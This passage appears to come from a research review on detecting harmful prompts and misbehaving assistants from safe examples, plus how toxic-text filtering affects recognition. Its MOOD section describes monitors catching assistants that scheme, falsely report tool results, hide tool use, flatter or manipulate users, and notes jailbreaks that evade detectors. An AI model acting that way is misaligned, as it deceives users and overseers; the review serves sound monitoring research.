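They compared T3 with systems trained on labelled harmful text. These included the guard models Llama Guard, DuoGuard and PolyGuard, Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service. Each cell below gives AUROC followed by the reported FPR@95. The last two columns show the system trained on labelled text that did best on each measure.

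| Benchmark | Harmful texts | T3, one-class support vector machine | T3, Gaussian mixture | Best labelled AUROC | Best labelled FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 0.994, 2.0% | 0.989, 2.5% | Perspective, 0.921 | Perspective, 51.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 0.968, 17.2% | 0.925, 20.8% | Perspective, 0.971 | Perspective, 14.1% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 0.958, 17.3% | 0.968, 15.8% | OpenAI, 0.891 | PolyGuard, 66.5% |
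| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.810, 58.5% | 0.758, 67.0% | Llama Guard, 0.889 | Llama Guard, 36.0% |
| OR-Bench | Toxic prompts | 0.934, 25.2% | 0.911, 22.2% | DuoGuard, 0.931 | Llama Guard, 14.8% |
| XSTest | Unsafe questions worded like harmless ones | 0.580, 87.6% | 0.679, 81.4% | DuoGuard, 0.842 | Perspective, 73.8% |

T3 is far ahead of the best labelled systems on OffensEval and AdvBench, about level with them on CivilComments and OR-Bench, and well behind them on HarmBench and XSTest. Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold reduction in false positives over the best baseline, which they take to be DuoGuard, with a false positive rate of 75.2%. Perspective did better than DuoGuard, and the reduction is 26-fold when T3 is compared with Perspective.

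OR-Bench measures how often a safety system flags harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of the benchmark's safe prompts, whereas the guard models were not trained on the benchmark. This is a legitimate use of acceptable examples, and a developer who knows what kind of traffic to expect could do the same. But the result doesn't show how T3 would handle such prompts after training only on ordinary ones.

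### What the percentages measure

The reported FPR@95 figures are probably not false alarm rates, although Ganguly and colleagues define them that way. They report 4.35% for a smaller test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones. No whole number of prompts out of 250 gives 4.35%, but 2 out of 46 does. The AdvBench and OR-Bench figures also correspond to whole numbers of harmful prompts, such as 82 out of 520 and 133 out of 600.

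The figures therefore appear to follow the 2017 convention from image detection, which counts missed outliers instead. If so, T3 misses 2% of the offensive tweets and 16% to 17% of the AdvBench requests while flagging 5% of safe prompts. The baselines' figures are reported in the same form, so the comparison between systems still holds.

Another problem affects guard models that answer only "safe" or "unsafe". Ganguly and colleagues turned Llama Guard's answers into fixed scores, such as 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", which leaves almost no choice of threshold. If the guard accepts 93% of safe prompts and the target is 95%, it can reach the target only by accepting every prompt, including the harmful ones. If the target is instead to catch 95% of harmful prompts, a guard that catches 93% can reach it only by flagging every prompt. In both cases FPR@95 is 100%, however good the guard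 may be at its own threshold.

On HarmBench, Llama Guard had an AUROC of 0.886 and an FPR@95 of 100%. When Ganguly and colleagues instead used the probability that the same model assigned to "safe", its AUROC barely changed, at 0.889, but its FPR@95 fell to 36%, well below T3's 58.5%. The many figures of 100% for guard models in their tables are therefore mostly due to how the models were scored.

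### Harm or genre?

The safe prompts and the offensive tweets differ in much more than harmfulness. The safe prompts are mostly complete requests to an assistant, while the tweets have hashtags, slang and fragments of arguments between strangers. A detector that flagged all tweets, offensive or not, might do just as well on this test. The obvious control is to run T3 on the harmless tweets in OffensEval's original collection and see how many it flags, but Ganguly and colleagues don't report doing this.

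XSTest removes most of this advantage. Its unsafe questions are short, grammatical and polite, like many of the questions in T3's safe training data, so the detector has to rely on what they ask for. The AUROC falls from 0.99 to between 0.58 and 0.68. XSTest also contains harmless questions that closely resemble the unsafe ones, but according to the stated procedure, the safe examples in the test still came from the general collections. T3 therefore did poorly even without having to distinguish XSTest's unsafe questions from the similar harmless ones.

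Simpler detectors show the same pattern more strongly. Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.73 on OffensEval, but 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on XSTest. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the harmful requests were usually closer to the centre of the safe data than the safe prompts were. These real prompts are an example of a narrow distribution inside a wide one, because the harmful requests are short, plain and similar to each other, whereas the safe prompts cover everything from poetry to tax.

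Ganguly and colleagues also tested detectors on safe and harmful examples from the same source, HH-RLHF, a collection in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. They treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method, including T3, did much better than chance. They attribute this to the data, because the chosen responses contain a good deal of toxic text and often differ from the rejected ones by only a few words. This explanation is fair, since a rejected response need not be harmful. However, they list HH-RLHF in an appendix as one source of the safe prompts used to train T3, so it is doubtful that the training set was free of harmful text.

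Genre may again have helped T3 in two other tests. The first used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of the test from their usual collections. They also counted a prompt as harmful if it was adversarial in form, even if it was labelled harmless. T3's AUROC on the human-labelled part was 0.89. The second test used 46 harmful requests rewritten to look like a student's questions, and T3's AUROC was 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that T3 can catch harmful requests that resemble safe ones. But all 46 were rewritten by the same method, so T3 may have picked up the method's style.

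The multilingual results have a similar weakness. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues infer that harm has the same geometric signature in every language. But they also describe the detector as trained only on English. If so, a Korean prompt would be unfamiliar to it whether or not the prompt was harmful. This effect can be strong, as one monitor flagged nearly all of Feng and colleagues' harmless Swahili conversations.

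The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) also did worse when the harmless prompts were more like the harmful ones. It tracks how a model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer, and it separated harmful prompts from routine requests to an assistant much better than from harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. One of these harmless prompts asks for an email requesting a user's login details, which has ordinary uses but is also what a fraudster would ask for.

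### Help from the rest of the batch

Two of T3's four measurements depend on the other prompts in the test batch. When Ganguly and colleagues removed those two measurements, the reported FPR@95 rose from at most 2% to between 21% and 35% on the benchmarks they tried. AUROC fell less, from at least 0.997 to between 0.949 and 0.967. A version that scores each prompt separately is therefore still useful for toxic text, but it misses many more cases at a fixed false alarm rate.

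The batch probably matters even more on AdvBench, where Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing. AdvBench's 520 requests resemble one another, so each one's nearest neighbours in the test batch are likely to be other AdvBench requests. In ordinary use, such a request would arrive without the other 519. The published comparison with and without the batch measurements did not include AdvBench, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.96 would remain without them.

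Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into a system that serves a language model to users, where it checked the text every 20 tokens as the model wrote. This added 1.5% to the running time with 500 prompts and 6% with 5,000. These tests measured only speed, not how well T3 detects harm in live traffic.

The choice of encoder also affects the results. Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with a four-billion-parameter encoder to see whether a better encoder would improve the simpler detectors. T3 did worse with this encoder. On OffensEval, its AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.891 and its FPR@95 rose from 2% to 41%. T3 still beat the simpler detectors, but a builder with only safe prompts could not have known which encoder would work better.

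### Misbehaving assistants

An assistant can also misbehave in response to an ordinary prompt, for example by telling a user that a failed task succeeded. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test whether monitors detect failures that their developers did not foresee. Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure.

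In three of the seven, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and only the assistant's responses are unusual, which largely avoids the genre problem with tweets and instructions. In these three, the assistant schemes in its written reasoning, flatters the user extravagantly, or steers the user into self-defeating behaviour. The other four, which are jailbreaks, false reports about tools, hidden uses of tools, and code with security holes, also have unfamiliar prompts. A language model checked samples of the training data and found few examples of most of these failures. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to the checker's mistakes.

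Every threshold was set so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
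| Hidden uses of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues' headline result is a rise in average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model had learned to recognise. For the seven new failures alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain, but the best monitor still misses about three in five cases.

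Adding both detectors raised recall on the new failures by 0.4 to 8.5 points across the six base models that Feng and colleagues tried. The gain was smallest for the largest Gemma model, which they suspect they had trained poorly. In the Qwen family, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors did slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. At a stricter false alarm rate of 0.5%, the gain from adding both detectors to the 9B guard model shrank to about two points on the eight-part average.

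The monitors flagged almost none of the insecure code, although programming was unlike most of the conversations in the guard model's training data. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance caught only 1.8% of the insecure code but flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations. The version with perplexity flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations, and the guard model alone flagged none. Twenty Swahili examples were enough to reduce the Mahalanobis monitor's rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, but a similar correction for insecure code would require examples of insecure code.

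These results don't show how well the detectors work without negative examples, because Feng and colleagues combined both with a guard model trained on many. Even the Mahalanobis detector's contribution relied largely on that training. Recall on the new failures was 38.1% when they measured the distance in the guard model's own activations, but 32% to 33% when they used the original pretrained model's activations, hardly better than the guard model's 31.3%.

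Feng and colleagues came closest to a test without labelled failures by using models trained only to follow general instructions. They gave each model written rules for good behaviour and asked it to score how well a conversation complied. The 9B Gemma model caught about 14% of the new failures at a 1% false alarm rate, and the other five base models caught none. A few safe conversations with very bad scores can cause this, because keeping false alarms at 1% then requires a threshold so strict that almost nothing else crosses it.

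The seven failures are new only relative to the monitors' later training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the base models' pretraining data may have included some of them, but argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly after pretraining. The pretraining data for T3's encoders very likely included harmful text too. So we can't tell from T3 or MOOD how well a detector could work when built on a model that was never trained on such material.

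### More kinds of labelled failure

Feng and colleagues tested whether training a guard model on more kinds of misconduct helps it catch unfamiliar kinds. They added some of the held-out failures to the training data and measured recall on the rest. Some of the failures resemble each other, so training on one kind of tool deception helps the model catch the other. The researchers wanted to know whether variety also helps, apart from this resemblance.

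They compared two arrangements for each failure. In the first, six guard models each learned about one of the six other failures, and a conversation counted as caught if any of the models flagged it. In the second, a single guard model learned about all six. Both arrangements benefit if the failures resemble each other, so an advantage for the second should come from learning about many kinds together.

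With Gemma 2 9B, the single model caught more scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool use (41% against 24%), but fewer jailbreaks (61% against 69%). The other differences were small, and the detection rate for insecure code stayed below 2% in both cases. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

The comparison is a little unfair to the single model. Each of the six separate models was allowed to flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could have flagged up to 6%, while the single model was limited to 1%. The single model's average recall on the failure left out of training was 52%, compared with 39% from adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to the original guard model. On this benchmark, labelled examples of *other* failures helped more than detectors fitted to safe conversations. A developer who has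 such examples should use them, and could add the detectors as well.

### How many flags are right?

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations and 1 in 1,000 involves serious misconduct. A monitor with the headline recall of 45.7% catches about 46 of the 100 bad conversations. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so only about 4% of its 1,045 flags are correct. With the 39.2% recall on new failures, the share is still about 4%, because false alarms greatly outnumber correct flags in both cases.

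For half of its flags to be right, the monitor would need the same recall at a false alarm rate of about 1 in 2,200, which is about one false alarm in the 2,160 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues used to set their thresholds. But recall would fall at such a strict threshold, as it did when they lowered the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

If 1,000 of the harmless conversations are in an unfamiliar language and the monitor flags 98% of them, the number of false alarms nearly doubles, and only about 2% of the flags are correct. At the same scale and a 5% false alarm rate, T3 would catch about 98 out of 100 offensive tweets but also flag almost 5,000 harmless prompts, so about 2% of its flags would be correct too.

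Whether this is acceptable depends on what the developer does with flagged conversations. Automatically blocking 999 legitimate users to stop 46 bad conversations would make most services unpleasant to use. But the developer could send flagged conversations to a second, more expensive check, which would then have to examine about 1,000 conversations instead of 100,000. About 1 in 23 of those would contain misconduct, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all conversations.

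### Other detectors

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard, which detects unfamiliar prompts to decide when a guard model needs updating. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. If both distances are large, it treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and trains the guard on it. In their test, AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of disguised attacks in ten styles, and 96.8% of its flags were correct.

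AdaptiveGuard is not a one-class method, since its training data included 12,233 unsafe prompts and 17,176 jailbreaks. The second figure also depends heavily on the test's mix of prompts, more than half of which were attacks. It implies that the system flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. At that rate, if only 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 3% of the flagged prompts would be attacks. Yang and colleagues updated the guard only on actual attacks, so their results don't show what it would learn from its false alarms. It could easily become worse if it trained itself to block every unfamiliar prompt.

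Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, come closer to testing detection from safe examples alone. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time (typically about 100 of 16,384). Their simpler detector groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the most frequently active features. It scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, measured on those features.

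Across six language models, this detector had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.94. Plain Mahalanobis distance was often nearly as good, at 0.76 to 0.91, while a linear probe trained with labelled unsafe examples scored 0.97 to 0.99. On one model, where the safe-only detector scored 0.91 and the probe 0.99, the detector ranked 8.6% of safe and unsafe pairs the wrong way round, compared with 0.7% for the probe. Chen and colleagues also found that their methods came close to the best achievable performance when calibrated with unsafe examples amounting to 1% of the data. All six models were instruction-tuned, which commonly includes training on harmful requests and refusals, so negative examples may have shaped these activations too.

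Developers are also extending the approach to prompts that combine text with images. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector that learns from harmless pairs of images and questions, and from altered copies of those pairs that stand in for attacks. It needs no real harmful examples, but its developers have to decide which alterations will resemble the attacks it is meant to catch.

Detection is harder against deliberate attackers, because every score has blind spots and attackers can search for prompts that exploit them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested detectors against an attacker who knew exactly how each one worked. These attacks reduced one existing method's recall to almost zero.

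Their own detector records which harmless reference prompts a new prompt most resembles at each layer of the language model, and flags unusual sequences. They fit it to harmless prompts without any examples of jailbreaks, although they allow the defender a small set of known malicious prompts as reference points. On one model, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, which is encouraging because such prompts cause trouble for simpler detectors. On another model, it still caught 85% of jailbreaks from an attacker who knew the method. However, the method relies on a chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests.

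## What does removing toxic text from pretraining do to recognising toxicity?

Language models pretrained on text with most of the toxic content removed can still recognise toxicity, but somewhat less well than models pretrained on unfiltered text. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests that use labelled toxic examples, so toxic text is scarce only in pretraining.

### An early measurement

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) wanted to stop models from producing abuse and to find out what side effects this would have. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of English web pages, and trained the same architecture on three filtered versions of C4. They filtered the data with the Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Removing every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 left 85%, 57% and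 22% of the documents, respectively.

The strictest filter greatly reduced toxic output. Welbl and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. That share fell from 44% to 17% for harmless prompts and from 87% to 41% for toxic prompts.

They also trained a linear probe to detect toxicity. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.78 on the standard model and 0.73 on the most heavily filtered one.

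The missing toxic text may not explain the whole drop. Only 0.6% of C4 documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, but the strictest filter removed 78% of all documents, so most of what it removed was probably harmless. The filtered model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and a weaker model may be worse at any classification task.

### Stricter filters, weaker recognition

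*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* gives toxicity-recognition scores at five filter strengths for two corpora, C4 and the Pile. The Pile combines web pages with books, research papers, code and other sources. The researchers pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of each corpus, then fine-tuned it separately on labelled examples from three collections, for 10,000 steps of 128 examples each.

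Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, and ToxiGen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups. DynaHate contains hate speech and harmless text written to fool a classifier, and the researchers used two rounds of it as separate tests. The recognition changes in the table are relative to the unfiltered model's AUROC and averaged over the four tests. The generation changes are averaged over three measures of how often a model produces toxic text.

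| Removed documents scoring above | C4 kept | ToxiGen AUROC, C4 | DynaHate round 4 AUROC, C4 | Recognition, C4 | Toxic generation, C4 | Recognition, Pile | Toxic generation, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.911 | 0.842 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.913 | 0.834 | −0.7% | 0.0% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | 0.906 | 0.839 | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −9.2% |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | 0.905 | 0.828 | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.0% | −18.1% |
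| 0.5 | 75.8% | 0.905 | 0.819 | −1.8% | −35.0% | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | 0.902 | 0.756 | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% | −31.1% |

Filtering reduces toxic generation far more than it reduces recognition of toxicity. The strictest filter on C4 halves toxic generation but lowers recognition by about 5%. Even the lowest AUROC in the table, 0.756, is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Most of the 5% drop comes from DynaHate, and the same C4 model loses less than one point of AUROC on ToxiGen. On the Pile, the strictest filter lowers the DynaHate round 4 score only from 0.841 to 0.813, so the large drop on C4 may partly reflect an unlucky run.

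The researchers could afford only one pretraining run per setting, which makes small differences hard to interpret. The paper's tables give two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, and these differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 points on one round of DynaHate. Most of the filters didn't change any single score by that much. The average over the four tests differs by only about 0.1 points between the two sets. All ten filtered models have a lower average than their unfiltered counterparts, and the average falls with each stricter filter on both corpora. We can therefore be fairly confident that filtering lowers the average score, though not about the exact size of the drop.

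Other experiments in the same paper suggest that having less text to learn from doesn't by itself explain why the models were worse at recognising toxicity. Removing all the code and mathematics took away 19% of the Pile and raised recognition by 0.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed about the same amount lowered it by 1.6%. Removing the books, which make up only 7% of the Pile but have the most toxic content, lowered it by 1.3%. Books also contain more varied prose than code does, so the loss of toxic text isn't the only possible explanation for that drop.

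A cleaner control would remove the same amount of harmless text from the same sources. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes such an experiment on small models, but it measured social bias rather than recognition. Dropping the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but didn't reduce bias as much.

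*A Pretrainer's Guide* also tested the opposite filter, removing the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores. Recognition rose by 1.4% and toxic generation by 15.6%. The paper recommends this kind of filter to developers whose main aim is to identify toxic text.

### How rare features get entangled

Li and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, approached the problem from the other direction, by adding toxic text to a clean corpus. They started from a theory about why a concept that is rare in training might be hard to find in a model's activations. A network often has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features have to overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

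E(*i*) = max over *j* ≠ *i* of | *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ |,

its overlap with whichever other feature is closest to it, ignoring sign. Take three features in two dimensions. If their directions are at 0°, 60° and 120°, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If they are at 0°, 20° and 100°, the first two have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has only 0.17.

High entanglement can cause false alarms. If a detector measures activation along *v*ᵢ and another feature overlaps with it by 0.94, that other feature alone produces 94% of the score that the target feature would. A probe's weights can be trained to cancel some of this overlap, but not all of it when there are too many features for the available dimensions.

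To see how entanglement depends on training data, Li and colleagues trained a toy transformer with only four dimensions in its main internal representation. The data came from three Markov chains, which choose each symbol according to the one before it. All three used the same four symbols. The researchers counted each combination of a chain and a last symbol as one feature, which gives 12 features. The largest entanglement among 12 features in four dimensions can't be lower than 0.43, however the network arranges them.

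The researchers made one chain rarer than the others and trained the network ten times at each level of rarity. When the chain was very rare, its features were more entangled than those of the other chains. As the chain's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

Li and colleagues suggest that toxicity in a filtered corpus is like the rare chain, so its direction may overlap heavily with the directions of unrelated but more common concepts. They didn't measure entanglement in their larger models, where the number of features is unknown, but they did measure how well those models, and probes trained on them, could recognise toxic text.

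### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

For the larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 1B on C4 plus posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture.

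They first gave each model four worked examples in the prompt and asked it whether a text from ToxiGen was toxic, yes or no. Recognition improved consistently as the share of 4chan text rose. The models don't seem to have improved because they got better at answering yes-or-no questions, since accuracy on BoolQ, a general test of such questions, was 58% with no 4chan text and 55% with the most. The prompted toxicity test is closer to detection without negative examples than the fine-tuning in *A Pretrainer's Guide*, because the model gets only four examples and its weights don't change.

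They then trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, using 8,960 ToxiGen texts with human labels and holding back a fifth of them for testing. Average accuracy was higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (*p* = 0.0002), which means the average probe classified between 12 and 21 more of the 1,792 test texts correctly. The model with 4chan text also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate.

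The narrow interval can make the difference look more certain than it is. Heads in the same network are not independent, and with only two seeds per mixture it is hard to tell how much the difference would vary between training runs.

Li and colleagues also found the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about six toxic tokens for the model trained only on C4 and 11 for the model also trained on 4chan text. This is weak evidence that the second model understands toxicity better, because most of the tokens in both lists are word fragments or unrelated words. The second list also includes "Jew" and "Jews", and a detector that associates these words with toxicity could flag harmless text about Jewish people.

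### Does better recognition make a model easier to steer?

A developer who can find the direction for toxicity in a model's activations can also push the model away from it. Li and colleagues did this with inference-time intervention, which changes the activations while the model generates text. They selected 30 attention heads whose probes detected toxicity accurately and shifted each head's activations in the less toxic direction. If that direction overlaps little with other features, the shift should reduce toxicity without much damage to the rest of the model's output.

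The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is the Perspective score of the generated text on a scale of 0 to 100. The prompts come from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
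|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text is more toxic than the C4 model, as expected. With steering of the same strength, it is less toxic on both sets of prompts. But medium and strong steering also harm its predictions more than the C4 model's, so comparing the models at equal loss is fairer. The 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering have almost the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is less than half as toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.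 Its advantage on both is clear only with weak steering. Li and colleagues had trained probes on ToxiGen texts, which may have helped on that test.

Better recognition also didn't always make steering more effective. Recognition kept improving as the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data rose to 25%. Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the C4 model's.

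The benefit extended to other ways of reducing toxicity, but its size varied. Ordinary fine-tuning left the C4 model with a ToxiGen toxicity of 39.3 and the 10% model with 37.6. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, left them at 38.9 and 27.5 respectively.

In a test with 200 prompts, strongly steered models gave harmful answers to 46% of automatically generated jailbreaks after training on C4 alone, and to 38.5% after training on C4 and 4chan text. The difference is 15 prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

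### Toxicity or 4chan?

Li and colleagues say they have given a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. An experiment on billion-parameter models with one source of toxic text is too limited to support that claim.

The clean corpus still contained toxic text. If 0.6% of it was toxic, as the document scores from Welbl and colleagues suggest, even the models trained without 4chan posts were trained on about 120 million toxic tokens. Other versions of C4 contain far more. The version in *A Pretrainer's Guide*, which lacks the original word-list filter, lost 24% of its data when the researchers removed documents with toxicity scores above 0.5. These experiments therefore compare models trained on less toxic text with models trained on more, and don't show what a model trained on none could recognise.

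The added posts also differ from web pages in ways other than toxicity. They are full of forum slang, and many discuss ethnic and religious groups, as ToxiGen does. A model might do better on ToxiGen because it has read more about these groups, or more informal argument. Li and colleagues added only 4chan text to C4, so their experiments can't separate these explanations from the effect of toxicity itself. Separating them would require adding harmless forum posts, including some about the same groups.

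### A larger experiment with a different design

Sam, Goyal and colleagues ran the closest check at a larger scale in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, about 30 times as many tokens as Li and colleagues used. One model trained only on text judged safe. Others also received material made from harmful documents, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. This material included rewritten documents that explain why something is dangerous and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some versions, they also inserted a special marker throughout harmful text.

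They then trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text, using labels from another language model. The probes did better the earlier the extra material started. The effect was slight without the marker and much clearer with it. But the marker is itself a label, so the models that received it had supervised practice at recognising harmful text during pretraining.

The results agree with the smaller studies but don't directly replicate them. No model was trained on harmful text that hadn't been rewritten or marked, and "unsafe" covers much more than toxicity. Models that started training on the extra material earlier were also trained on more of it, so the probe results can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

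The model trained only on safe text was also the most likely to continue harmful requests when generating text in the ordinary way, before any further training. This doesn't show whether it recognised the requests as harmful, because a model may recognise a harmful request and still comply with it.

### What happens without labels?

A detector that flags text the model predicts poorly needs no labelled toxic text, and filtering the pretraining data could make it better. Welbl and colleagues measured how well their models predicted web pages with different toxicity scores. The strictest filter raised average loss per token from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic pages (perplexity from about 10 to 12) and from 2.62 to 3.52 on the most toxic (about 14 to 34). General weakness doesn't explain the increase on the most toxic pages, because a model a third of the size trained on unfiltered data had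 a loss of only 2.91 on them.

Filtering can therefore make toxic text stand out more in a model's predictions while making it slightly harder for a trained classifier to recognise. But Welbl and colleagues didn't test perplexity as a detector, and averages don't show how much the scores of toxic and harmless pages overlap.

A detector that flags text with high loss would also flag many harmless tweets if its threshold were low enough to catch most toxic web pages. The model trained on filtered data had an average loss of 3.52 on toxic web pages. Even without filtering, average loss was 4.77 on tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans and 5.53 on tweets in African-American English.

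Filtering raised loss more on African-American English than on the other dialect, and among texts about ethnic groups, it raised loss most on those about Hispanic Americans. Part of the cause may be that the filter, Perspective, is more likely to score African-American English as toxic.

Surprise may also be a poor guide to toxicity because the words in toxic text are often familiar. Rathi and Radford found that their models could still pick out medical text after filtering. They suggest that toxicity is harder to recognise because a filtered model has already seen the same words in harmless contexts.

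## Why can a model trained without medical text still pick it out?

Rathi and Radford found that a language model pretrained without medical text scores close to chance on medical exams, but a linear probe can pick out medical tokens from its activations almost as well as from an unfiltered model's. They think the model only has to tell unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. Toxic remarks consist mostly of familiar words, which would explain why filtering hurts recognition more for toxic text than for medical text.

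### Three ways to remove medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models of this size can learn enough of it for tests to detect when that knowledge is lost. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, virology and neurology, but excludes psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

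Document removal drops every page that a classifier labels medical. This discards a good deal of harmless text, because only about half the tokens on the dropped pages were medical. It also leaves in a lot of medical text, because the classifier flagged only 18% of pages, while about 77% had at least one medical token. At least 59% of all pages therefore contained medical tokens and were kept.

Loss masking keeps every page but skips the medical tokens when computing the training loss. In "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", the model receives the whole sentence as input but isn't trained to predict "insert the catheter". Token removal also replaces those three words with a placeholder, so they never appear in the input.

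All three filters reduced the 1.8-billion-parameter models' scores to around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Scores in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. The models' written answers were often wrong in odd ways. One model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat.

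In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied token removal to models of up to about a billion parameters and found a similar drop in capability. In their largest model, token removal raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 3.04, compared with 0.12 for general questions. They measured lost knowledge and how quickly fine-tuning restores it, but did not test whether the model can still recognise the subject.

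### Probes and refusals

Rathi and Radford tested how well models recognize medical text, using linear probes trained on labelled examples. The filtered models were only marginally worse than the unfiltered ones. The small models trained with token filtering performed worst, and the gap closed as the models grew.

The labels make this result harder to interpret. If the activations encode the current word, a probe can learn from the labels that "catheter" and "biopsy" are medical, even if the model has learned nothing about either. A probe on an untrained network would show how much of the result comes from this, but Rathi and Radford compared only trained models.

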